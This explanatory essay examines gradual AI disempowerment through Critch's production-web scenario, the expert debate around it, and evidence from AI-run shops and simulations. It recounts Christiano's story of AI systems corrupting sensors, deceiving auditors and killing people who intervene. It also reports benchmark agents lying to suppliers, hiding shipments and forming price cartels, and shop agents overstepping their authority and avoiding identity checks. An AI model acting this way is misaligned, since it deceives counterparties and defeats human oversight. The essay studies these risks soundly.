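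*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to the paper, argues that an owner could compete by letting AI make as much money as possible with no check-ins or other oversight. If the AI is loyal, the money is still there when the owner wants it. Its author expects this to concentrate wealth in few hands, but guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

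The same response doubts that AI would stay only partly loyal for long. Companies could have millions of AI systems work on alignment for years, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people. If those systems were fairly loyal, they would make progress, and their more loyal successors would make more. In the check-in game, h would shrink towards zero. But the author also tried to argue the opposite case and found it more convincing than expected. Customers might prefer AI that flatters them, and companies might stop selling truthful AI because it made them look bad. Owners would then have no honest AI to warn them, even though engineers knew how to build it.

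Kulveit replied that the answer depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that a system does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts in a way that isn't terrible, he thinks people could still lose power. If it means acting on what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought, he accepts that they wouldn't. He also expects an institution's AI to serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Kings once had a large say over customs duties and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has no real control over them. Another reader objected that English kings hadn't lost power quietly, since Parliament's supporters beheaded one and overthrew another.

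In a related discussion, a defender of the paper proposed a contest between two teams of people and AI, in which the more powerful team survives. One team tells its AI to become as powerful as possible. The other adds that its people must stay in charge. The defender expected the first team to win and its people to lose control. A critic answered that loyal AI could gather power just as quickly and leave people to decide in the end how to use that power. The critic said the only extra time needed would be for making the AI loyal.

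The critic gave a rough example in which either team might start up to three months ahead, with every possible lead equally likely. The careful team spends one month on alignment, with a 50% chance of success. It then finishes first a third of the time, and its AI is loyal in half of those cases, so its chance of winning with people in charge is one in six. Without the delay, it would have had a one in two chance of winning. By these numbers, competition can be very dangerous while companies are still learning to make AI loyal, even if loyal AI costs almost nothing to use afterwards.

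### What loyalty would leave unsolved

Companies with fully loyal AI could still follow steps 1 to 4, but their owners should be able to stop the process at step 6 or 7 by asking what was happening and demanding their money. So Christiano and Kosoy are right that the story as Critch wrote it includes misaligned AI. Critch said he would have called the companies "imperfectly aligned" but was happy to accept "misaligned". His more lasting point is that boards may knowingly choose less loyal AI because their competitors have done so.

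People without shares would get no protection from AI that served only shareholders. Even shareholders could suffer from damage to things nobody owns. Suppose 100 companies with different owners can each save $10 million by releasing a harmful gas, and each company's gas does $50 million of damage, spread evenly among the owners of all 100. A company's own owners bear only $500,000 of the damage it causes, so its loyal AI can truthfully report that releasing the gas would make them richer. If every company does the same, each group of owners gains $10 million and loses $50 million.

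A loyal AI should tell its board this as well, and recommend an agreement to stop. But it can't commit the other 99 companies to it, and any company that broke the agreement would gain $9.5 million. Carl Shulman, another commenter, expected governments with honest AI advisers to impose a solution before such a race killed everyone. Critch was less sure that rival powers would manage it.

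## Why might governments fail to stop it?

In steps 5 and 6 of Critch's scenario, regulators lose sight of what the companies are doing, and after that nobody can redirect or stop them. But a state can tax a company, jail its directors, cut off its electricity or send soldiers to its factory. The scenario needs a reason why no major state would do any of this in time.

### A bargain among a few powers

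Carl Shulman doubted that every government would fail to stop the production web. He pointed out to Critch that a few powers account for much of the world's output. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produce more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion.

By those figures, they produce about 42% of the total. But Shulman seems to have mixed two measures, because the world figure adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries and the others don't. The world economy was about $85 trillion at market exchange rates in 2020, which makes their share nearly two thirds. Shulman added that AI and computing are even more concentrated.

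He argued that these governments already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction, and that they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Honest AI advisers would tell them that an unregulated race was going to kill everyone, including the leaders. The advisers would also help a government suppress any company that tried to overthrow it. A handful of powers could force a slowdown internationally, because they are few enough to strike a bargain and rich enough to give up a lot of efficiency and still stay ahead of smaller rivals.

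Shulman compared the leaders' motive to the fear of nuclear war rather than to concern about the climate, where most of the benefit of acting goes to other people. The slow version of the production web would at first look more like the climate problem, because as long as goods are cheap and nobody has died, leaders would fear for their lives only if they believed a forecast.

Much therefore depends on the advisers. Another commenter imagined governments handing military decisions to AI that had done well in other fields, while both the leaders and the AI sincerely overrated its competence. Shulman replied that AI powerful enough to be trusted that way should also be able to forecast the danger. The commenter answered that governments had trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before.

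In a later debate, one participant imagined asking an AI adviser whether people were losing control. The adviser said yes, and that only a massive reform of government would help. It refused to explain how to destabilise a government, because that would be illegal, and offered mental health advice. An honest warning is of little use to someone who can't act on it, but Shulman was thinking of presidents and party leaders, who have the power to act.

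His one exception was that the bargain could fail if AI let tiny companies or countries match the great powers in AI or weapons of mass destruction before the great powers could block them.

A great power would probably have enough warning if a rival threatened it only through economic growth. Suppose a small country has a hundredth of the great power's output. The great power restricts automation and grows by 3% a year, while the small country's economy doubles every year. The small country catches up in about seven years, or about eleven if its first two doublings take four years and two, in line with Binder's estimates. The great power could use those years to cut off the small country's supply of chips. It would have much less time if the small country needed only software or a new pathogen to become dangerous.

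### Critch's estimates

Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that American and Chinese cultures would not race to the bottom in giving up control of their AI. Shulman gave no percentage, but said that the two countries might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that such a race would end in human extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance that a single power or system would take over the world.

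These estimates are Critch's personal judgements from 2021, expressed as odds at which he would bet, and aren't based on a model or data. He said both had fallen considerably in about three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments had begun pressing to regulate the industry. By 2024 he gave much higher estimates for somewhat different routes to disaster. The 2021 estimates are therefore better evidence of how he ranked the two dangers than of how likely either one is.

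Shulman thought most of the risk would disappear if AI systems reliably tried to help their users and didn't lie to them, whether one company or many built them. In his view, competition matters mainly because it tempts people to give untrustworthy AI too much freedom.

### Could one lenient country undo the rest?

In story 1c, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and stricter countries give in. In a similar scenario in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), world leaders recognise the shared danger and sign agreements to slow automation, but any country that cheats takes markets from those that comply, whose economies shrink.

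Countries don't always race to the bottom. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* mentions research on races to the top and to the middle, and the suggestion that competition will differ by industry. Strict rules can survive if breaking them costs a company more than obeying them.

Suppose a company earns 100 a year. Following a strict country's rules would cost it 5, and operating from a lenient country instead would cost it 2. The strict country also bans sales by companies that don't follow its rules, wherever they are based. The table shows how the company's choice depends on where it earns its money.

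| Share of profit earned in the strict country | Yearly cost of obeying | Yearly cost of leaving | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 5 | 22 | Obey |
| **10%** | 5 | 12 | Obey |
| **3%** | 5 | 5 | No difference |
| **1%** | 5 | 3 | Leave |

A country with many customers can impose its rules on companies far beyond its borders, but this power weakens as the production web forms. A company that once sold batteries to drivers and now sells them to automated mines has less to lose from a ban on selling to drivers.

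Governments would still control some things the companies need, such as land, minerals and chips. Computing is concentrated, as Shulman points out, so a lenient country can't host many automated companies if nobody will sell it chips. Once the loop is closed, the companies make their own chips and this power fades too. Governments therefore have the most power before step 4, when there is little visible harm to justify using it.

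### When monitoring works and then fails

Governments in story 1c demand detailed reports, which could cover millions of deals a day. Inspectors can make this volume more manageable by checking a random sample. If one deal in a thousand is harmful, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one harmful deal.

An inspector must also recognise the harmful deal, which is much harder. If inspectors recognise only one in a hundred of the harmful deals they check, they need to check 300,000 deals to have the same chance of catching one. They would probably use an AI system to check them.

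Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes where that arrangement eventually leads. He wrote it before Critch's post but published it afterwards, noting that the two were similar in many ways. The governments in his story are more competent than those in Critch's, and more competent than he expected real governments to be.

AI systems run factories, invest money and design weapons, and people increasingly judge them by results. Early failures are obvious. An AI financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the messages coming out of it to make everything look fine. Developers fix these failures by penalising fraud that comes to light later, auditing the auditors, and installing so many sensors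 that tampering with one would show up on others.

The approach works for a long time. When drones begin to threaten cities, new rules make each attack traceable to somebody who must pay for the damage. Countries sign treaties against the worst abuses. Nobody is dying, so people can tell that the treaties work, but they can't tell what the treaties do.

The automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, so investigators can follow a machine along the supply chain without learning what it is for. They can ask ordinary AI auditors, which report no problem. They can also ask sceptical ones, which always report a problem but can't explain it in terms people understand. People stop listening after many false alarms.

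At the end, machines corrupt or destroy the sensors so thoroughly that no report shows anything wrong. People who try to intervene are stopped or killed. The AI systems had learned to prevent reports of trouble. For years they had to prevent trouble to do that, but once they could control the reports directly, they could keep them clean without preventing the trouble itself.

In Christiano's story, an auditor that really cared about what was happening in the factory would have helped a great deal, but more inspectors or longer reports wouldn't have, because machines had built the sensors and other machines judged what the sensors recorded. The story therefore supports step 5 only if the regulators' own AI is misaligned, and Christiano said he had made alignment harder in the story than he expected it to be in reality. The story centres on a period of about three years, and he thought it would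 be much less frightening if change came more slowly and people had time to solve the problems.

At one point in the story, people still understand enough to shut everything down. The United States keeps going because its AI systems produce good forecasts of what would happen if it stopped and China didn't. Honest advice about a rival can make an agreement with it seem urgent, but can also make stopping alone look foolish.

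### Dependent governments and contented voters

A government might also hesitate because it depends on the companies' taxes. If automated companies provide 5% of its tax revenue, it can close them and borrow to cover the gap, but if they provide 80%, it may be unable to pay pensions or the police the following month. Heavy taxes on automated companies, which would help people share in the gains, could therefore make a shutdown harder unless the government kept large reserves.

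Voters may not ask their governments to stop the production web. In the scenario from *The AI Risk Spectrum*, people are at first as content as they are in Critch's stories, and they also think resistance is pointless.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) finds this kind of passivity implausible. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account for describing societies that slide towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. He argues that every feedback in these accounts makes the danger worse. People respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. If customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, people who expected to lose control to automated companies might strike, riot or elect a government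 hostile to those companies long before they lost it.

This is a good reason to doubt that step 6 would go smoothly. But the resistance might fail, or come only after the companies can operate without human workers. Jedlička also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds and some choices to become hard to reverse. Protests in one country could then drive companies to another.

### Would states still need their citizens?

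*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that states serve ordinary people partly because they need people's labour and taxes. A state that got both from AI would lose some of its reasons to look after its citizens. Politicians might still pass laws, but AI systems would increasingly advise them on what to pass, write the text and explain what it meant. The paper says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping people's gradual loss of influence.

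*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* makes the same argument from history. Industry brought workers together in cities, where they could organise and strike, and governments came to depend on mass taxation and mass armies. AI could weaken each of these sources of ordinary people's power while making surveillance cheaper. A week-long general strike cuts a country's annual output by about 1.2% if workers produce 60% of that output, but by only about 0.02% if they produce 1%, a loss small enough for a government to wait out the strike.

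*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI by the tokens it processes, compares a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes to an oil state. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and says most people there live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have shared enough oil money to make most citizens fairly well off while giving them little political power. The comparison therefore better illustrates how people could lose control of their government than how they could go hungry.

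Norway is a more hopeful case. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) notes that Norway, a democracy, invests its oil profits in a fund, plausibly for the benefit of most citizens. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it still depends on its people's work. Its example suggests setting up such a fund, or a tax, while voters still have leverage. *Position* likewise urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so.

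Another reply is that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that defends a corporate form for AI agents, makes this argument and holds that protection against disempowerment must be political. However, a vote constrains a government only if officials, police and soldiers act on the result, and AI could replace many of them too.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states might neglect most of their citizens, but asks how the people in charge would also lose power. Its author counts only dozens of people who control the leading countries and AI companies. They deal with each other repeatedly, so each can punish another for cheating, and truthful AI could warn them and help them negotiate. They could also tax any income that AI systems earned at more than 50%. Because the danger would build up gradually, people would be able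 to study it and respond. However, the number of parties might grow. The same author's attempt to argue the opposite case involved about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs, with hundreds of other firms adapting their products.

This reply is weaker for the middle of the production web story, when land becomes expensive, than for the end, when the air is at risk. A government that didn't need its citizens might let the poorest go hungry, but it would still have every reason to keep the air breathable for its own leaders.

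### Two policies on AI agents

Britain's rules for AI agents in finance are an early test of step 5. In December 2025, Jessica Rusu of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's financial regulator, said that agents bring new risks mainly because they can act fast. She said the FCA would use existing rules to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing (The Star, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025).

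*The Mills Review*, which the FCA published in July 2026, looked at how AI could change personal finance. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the review says that consumers must be able to give an agent limited authority, which others can verify and the consumer can take back. It also says that businesses need to know which agent they are dealing with and whom it represents, but that Britain doesn't yet define an identity for AI agents. In October the FCA announced plans for a framework covering identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

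Guidance for companies followed in November. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments quickly and on a large scale. Companies must work out which of these activities need authorisation, and check again if a product that was outside the rules at launch later changes.

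A regulator is writing rules while most people are still wary of AI shopping agents. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) describes a survey in which only 24% of consumers were willing to let an AI agent both shop and pay.

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains that a bank may be able to see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Companies could close this gap in the records by attaching a signed instruction to each payment. The gap also differs from the one in Critch's story, where the payments themselves disappear from view.

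These rules mainly protect people who use financial services, so they would do less about a deal in which the battery company's AI buys lithium from a mine's AI. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) observes that most published advice on AI agents helps organisations protect themselves, because organisations will pay for it. Preventing harm from interactions among many agents is a job for governments, and the article found that this problem had received little attention.

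Governments also can't hold a company's boss responsible if it doesn't have one. In 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create "non-human corporations", which AI agents or robots could run. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), such a company could sign contracts and hold assets without any human shareholders, but a person would still have to answer for its debts.

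BusinessDay describes the bill as part of a plan to attract AI investment with light regulation and low taxes, and compares it to Delaware's success in attracting American companies. This is the kind of competition that story 1c describes. osna.fm's *Argentina Plans Legal Framework for Humanless AI Companies* reports that when a German newspaper asked Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, about the risks, he said he hoped Europe would keep its current stance. But one bill in a country with less than 1% of the world's output is far from a race, and Britain was tightening its supervision of AI agents in the same year.

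The historian Yuval Noah Harari, one of the critics quoted in PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, warned that legal status would give AI-run companies access to financial, economic and political systems. Argentina's government replied through the Presidencia de la Nación that greater risks make legal status more useful, because it identifies which assets belong to an activity. That would help a creditor or an accident victim claim compensation.

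People would have less control over a company without shareholders. It would have no owner to demand a dividend or ask why it is buying farmland, and the person who answers for its debts may care only that it stays solvent. Other countries could refuse to deal with such a company. British banks, for example, could refuse to open an account for it until a named person took responsibility for its conduct. A company with British customers would probably find such a person, but one that sold only to other automated companies might never apply for an account.

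## How well can AI systems run companies and trade with each other today?

An AI system can do a company's work without deciding what the company does. At the battery company, software might write all the code for the machines while human managers still chose which batteries to make. Even if software made that choice too, the company could still sell every battery to a human driver. In a production web, such companies would also have to trade with each other, with no human buyer involved. News reports about "AI-run companies" often don't distinguish between these cases, although an AI that codes well may manage a company poorly, and even one that manages well may sell only to people.

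The table shows how far the first four steps had gone by early December 2026.

| Step | Status | What has happened | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Firms hand over management and engineering** | Partly observed | AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies and manages a few experimental shops | A large company with AI at the top |
| **2. Firms that automate less fall behind** | Partly observed | In some studies, companies that invested in AI grew faster | AI managers that outcompete human ones |
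| **3. Automated firms trade mainly with each other** | Not observed | AI agents bargain with each other in simulations and small trials | Automated firms that supply one another |
| **4. They no longer need outside input or human workers** | Not observed | Robots do some factory work | A firm that can do all its own physical work |

### Engineering is ahead of management

Step 1 has gone furthest in software. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Its engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it. This looks more like Critch's story 1b, where AI replaces engineers before managers, than story 1a. But the figure doesn't show who decided what the code should do, and a company that sells a coding tool probably uses it more than most companies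 do.

AI can now also organise large engineering projects. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that, in an experiment, an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model directed more than 1,000 AI helpers around the clock for eight days and produced a system that runs on a laptop. The model did much of an engineering manager's work, though a person chose the project.

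AI is less reliable at ordinary office work. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%. If Gemini's score meant it had a 54% chance of completing any one task, and the tasks were independent, it would have a 16% chance of completing three in a row. A company could raise that chance by having people check the work between tasks, but step 1 is supposed to remove that kind of job.

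*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how six recent models performed on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a serious fault in an AI manager deciding whether to keep a human employee. However, Epoch AI is a small research organisation, and much of the work in a larger company is more routine.

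### A simulated year with a vending machine

Running a company takes months of consistent decisions, so a good score on short tasks doesn't prove that an AI can do it. To test this, the San Francisco startup Andon Labs built *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which an AI agent gets $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as possible. The agent finds suppliers, bargains by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, deliveries arrive late and unhappy customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and ends early if the agent fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

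When Andon Labs released the first version in late 2024, every model failed. According to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, even the best one, Claude Sonnet 3.5, emailed the FBI to report a financial cybercrime and declared its business metaphysically impossible. By September 2026, the best models made steady profits in the harder second version. The table uses results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Its last column subtracts the $500 and the cost of running the AI.

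| Model | Average balance after a year | Cost of the AI | Gain after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** (OpenAI) | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 |
| **GPT-6 Sol** (OpenAI) | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** (Anthropic) | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 |

A cheap model therefore earned nearly as much as the highest-earning one. If real businesses worked the same way, the price of AI would hardly slow step 1.

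A capable person could still do much better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 a year, four times as much as GPT-6 Astra. The best score has risen by about $822 a month and at that rate would take nearly five more years to reach $63,000. That rate is a poor guide, though, because a single release can bring a much larger jump. GPT-6 Sol, for example, made 50% more than the model it replaced. The $63,000 also assumes good play, and many human shopkeepers would earn less.

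Andon Labs also checked how the models made their money. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. Opus 5.5 was paying one supplier $1.35 per soda when it told another that it paid $1.00. The first supplier had refused its request for that price, but the second believed the claim and matched it. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's AI company, wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments in its notes.

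The instructions tell each agent that only its bank balance counts, so these agents were serving their principal at other people's expense. But the agent that made the most money, GPT-6 Astra, never lied. That bears on Critch's argument with Christiano, which was partly about whether ruthless companies would outcompete decent ones, though one model in one simulation can't settle the question.

### What happened in real shops?

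A real shop has to deal with customers who play tricks and with problems that nobody thought to simulate. In 2025, in the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an older version of Claude managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money, gave in to employees who wanted discounts, and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

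In December 2025 Anthropic published the results of a second phase, with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now track customers, see what it had paid for its stock, and research suppliers online. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was a rule that Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but they were more realistic.

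Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. Seymour Cash turned down more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many weaknesses. A company that replaced both its managers and its auditors with copies of one model could have the same problem on a larger scale.

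People had to step in regularly. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After reports of shoplifting, Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, offered a colleague a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. After a colleague misled it about a vote on the AI chief executive's name, it also announced that an employee named Mihir had become the real chief executive. Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed a lot of human support.

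Andon Labs then moved from office fridges to a shop in San Francisco. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock and recruited the staff. Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) reports that Luna posted job advertisements within five minutes, attracted about a hundred applicants and invited 20 to online interviews. Luna didn't hide that it was an AI but didn't volunteer it, and many applicants never realised.

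In August 2026 Luna, an AI store manager, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the store's attendance policy but had forgotten it and needed a reminder, according to Stan (2026), *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. A human manager would probably have acted sooner.

The store also loses money. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the local news site SFGate, who found in September that the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 and that sales were far below the cost of the AI. The true loss may be larger. Two full-time workers at $20 an hour would cost about $7,000 a month, so rent and wages alone would come to more than $70,000 over five months. Since the balance fell by only $40,000 and sales were low, Andon Labs probably pays some of the bills with other money. At a profit margin of 50%, the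 store would need to sell about $950 a day just to cover rent and wages. When a journalist from *IEEE Spectrum* visited, two customers had come in during the past hour and neither had bought anything.

A human manager might also have failed in this shop, and Andon Labs has no second store run by a person for comparison. Even so, the result doesn't support step 2, because this store would pose no threat to a company that kept its human managers. A business that relied on its sales to survive would already be in trouble, but this store stays open because its owners want to learn from it.

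Mona is the agent that runs Andon Labs' café in Stockholm. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays the story that it ordered 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf for such purchases.

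A more important problem was that many Swedish suppliers ask for BankID, a digital proof of identity that only people can have. Vedomosti reports that Mona signed a three-year electricity contract with Vattenfall because it didn't ask for BankID, rather than looking for the cheapest deal. Automated companies in step 3 also choose partners that are easy for software to deal with. Mona's case differs because Vattenfall is an ordinary company with human staff, but it does show an AI manager accepting a potentially worse deal to avoid a check designed for people. If enough customers did the same, suppliers would have a commercial reason to drop such checks.

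### Does any company run without a human decision-maker?

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes its businesses as having no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026). Reports disagree about how true this is. The SFGate reporter wrote that people must rubber-stamp every decision the AI Luna makes. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna says it ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, arranged to sell artists' work and changed staff schedules without anyone's approval. It says it turns to "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. Both accounts are weak evidence, since one is an AI's description of its own independence and the other is based on a single visit by a reporter.

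The store is more like a branch with an AI manager than a company with an AI board, because people made the biggest decisions. The founders chose to open a shop, signed the lease, supplied the money and can close the business at any time. Andon Labs is also the legal employer of the staff and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends only on an AI's judgment.

Company law usually requires human directors. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, every director must be human, and Britain requires at least one who is. Directors can delegate most of their work, so these laws make somebody responsible without ensuring that this person understands what the company is doing. A board that approved every recommendation from its AI, like the boards in story 1a, could meet these requirements, though its members might still be sued for neglecting their duties.

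There may be a way around the requirement in the United States. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, a more flexible kind of business than a corporation, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that this would work. Argentina's bill for "non-human corporations" would explicitly allow something similar.

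Some startups already market agents that run companies. In September 2026, Andon Labs launched Pion, an agent meant to run any company, with access to email, phone, banking and a web browser. It is a research preview with a waiting list. Y Combinator's *NanoCorp* advertises companies that customers create with a single prompt and an agent then runs "with no human intervention". The advertisement includes no results. Even if the product works as described, the customer owns the company and has told it to maximise revenue.

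### When both sides of a deal are AI

AI agents have already traded real goods with each other. In April 2026 Anthropic ran a market in which Claude bought and sold on behalf of 69 employees, and no person took part in the bargaining. *Andon Labs lance Pion* reports 186 deals worth about $4,000 in total, an average of roughly $21 each. Anthropic ran four parallel versions of the market. Some agents got clearly better prices than others, and the people they represented couldn't tell.

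This is useful evidence for step 5, in which outsiders lose track of what automated companies do, because even the owners of the goods couldn't judge how well their agents had bargained. It is not an example of step 3, because people owned everything Claude sold and received everything it bought, except for 19 ping-pong balls that one agent bought for itself.

Agents also compete and make agreements in a version of Vending-Bench where several of them run vending machines at the same location. In one set of games, they emailed each other under pseudonyms and soon began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games and broke 11 agreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

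Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it every time, according to Andon Labs. Developers can evidently change how agents treat their competitors, at least in a simulation, which is relevant to Critch's first remedy, changing the agents themselves. But Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers, so the improvement in one kind of behaviour didn't carry over to another.

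In 2025, Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses such as restaurants. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better offers. Critch expected automated companies to prefer fast partners because speed was worth paying for. The Microsoft result suggests that they might prefer fast partners even when speed isn't worth paying for. That would be a flaw in the buyer, and a company that noticed it could correct it by making its agent wait for several offers.

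Trade between automated companies also needs a way to pay. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claudius no access to payment systems, so that a person would check each purchase. A year later, Luna had a credit card. Companies are also building payment systems for agents. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released x402, which lets a program pay for an online service in digital currency, and Google published a standard for purchases by agents. To tell whether step 3 has begun, one would have to look at payments in which one automated company buys supplies from another. A large volume of agent payments wouldn't be enough by itself, because it could include purchases for people, such as an agent buying its user a train ticket.

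Early in 2026, tens of thousands of agents gathered on Moltbook, a social network for AI. In *Import AI 443*, Clark, who works at Anthropic, found posts about security flaws, cryptocurrency scams and whether agents should treat Claude as a god. He asked what would happen if such agents had a currency for trading with each other. Critch's story 1d begins with agents that have such a currency. The agents on Moltbook, however, mostly talked. They had no mines or factories to trade with, and many ran on their users' own computers, which those users could switch off.

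### Physical work still needs people

Step 4 is the furthest away, because AI has improved much faster at office work than at physical work. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes agents that make all the business decisions for seven vending machines in company offices, but pay Andon Labs a fee when they need somebody to fill the shelves. This arrangement, in which an agent in effect manages human contractors, could spread widely without making any company independent of human workers.

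AI models are getting better at controlling robots, at least in simulation. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, the previous version. Hindustan Times reports that the new model did better even on tasks Anthropic had never explicitly trained it for. General-purpose models might therefore learn to control robots sooner than their record in shops suggests. But real robots can drop things, wear out and need spare parts, and robots in a closed loop would also have to mine raw materials and build and repair one another.

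The San Francisco store depends on its human clerk, who told *IEEE Spectrum* that he almost runs the shop himself while an AI keeps a checklist. He considers Luna a decent manager, especially when he needs time off. He sometimes ignores its instructions to check the stockroom because that would leave nobody watching the sales floor. Luna has also repeatedly asked him to pick up a built-in electrical cover that it mistakes for a loose coaster in photographs of the floor.

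## What is a bounded-services architecture, and what does it say about competition?

Andon Labs gave Luna a shop and left it to work out most of the rest. The company could instead have bought the same work as separate tasks, such as a sales forecast, a list of suppliers or a staff schedule for the week. Each task ends, and somebody has to ask for the next one. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes what very advanced AI could look like if people built all of it this way. Many AI safety researchers at the time expected such AI to be a single agent with its own goals.

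### What makes a service bounded?

In Drexler's model, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. The battery company might use one service to inspect cells, another to plan deliveries and a third to coordinate the other two. Some services develop new ones on request, so the collection can grow without needing a single system that can do everything. The collection can include agents, such as self-driving cars, as long as they are stable and have a defined task.

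A bounded system needs limits on its time and resources as well as its scope. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pointing out, in a conversation around 1990, that even a system with the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. The system's score therefore also has to fall when it uses more computing power or causes side effects. Under those conditions, Drexler argues, making a system better at its task also restricts what else it can do, just as a bus will never set a land speed record. Developers who care about cost will leave out abilities the task doesn't need, because those abilities cost money to build and run.

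Suppose a perfect translation of a contract is worth $100, each hour of computing removes half of the remaining errors, and an hour costs $2. The first hour adds $50 of value and the fifth adds about $3. The sixth would add only $1.56, so the translation system stops after five. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the system would stop after 12 hours. A system that aimed to make money and could turn every $1 into $1.35 would have no such stopping point.

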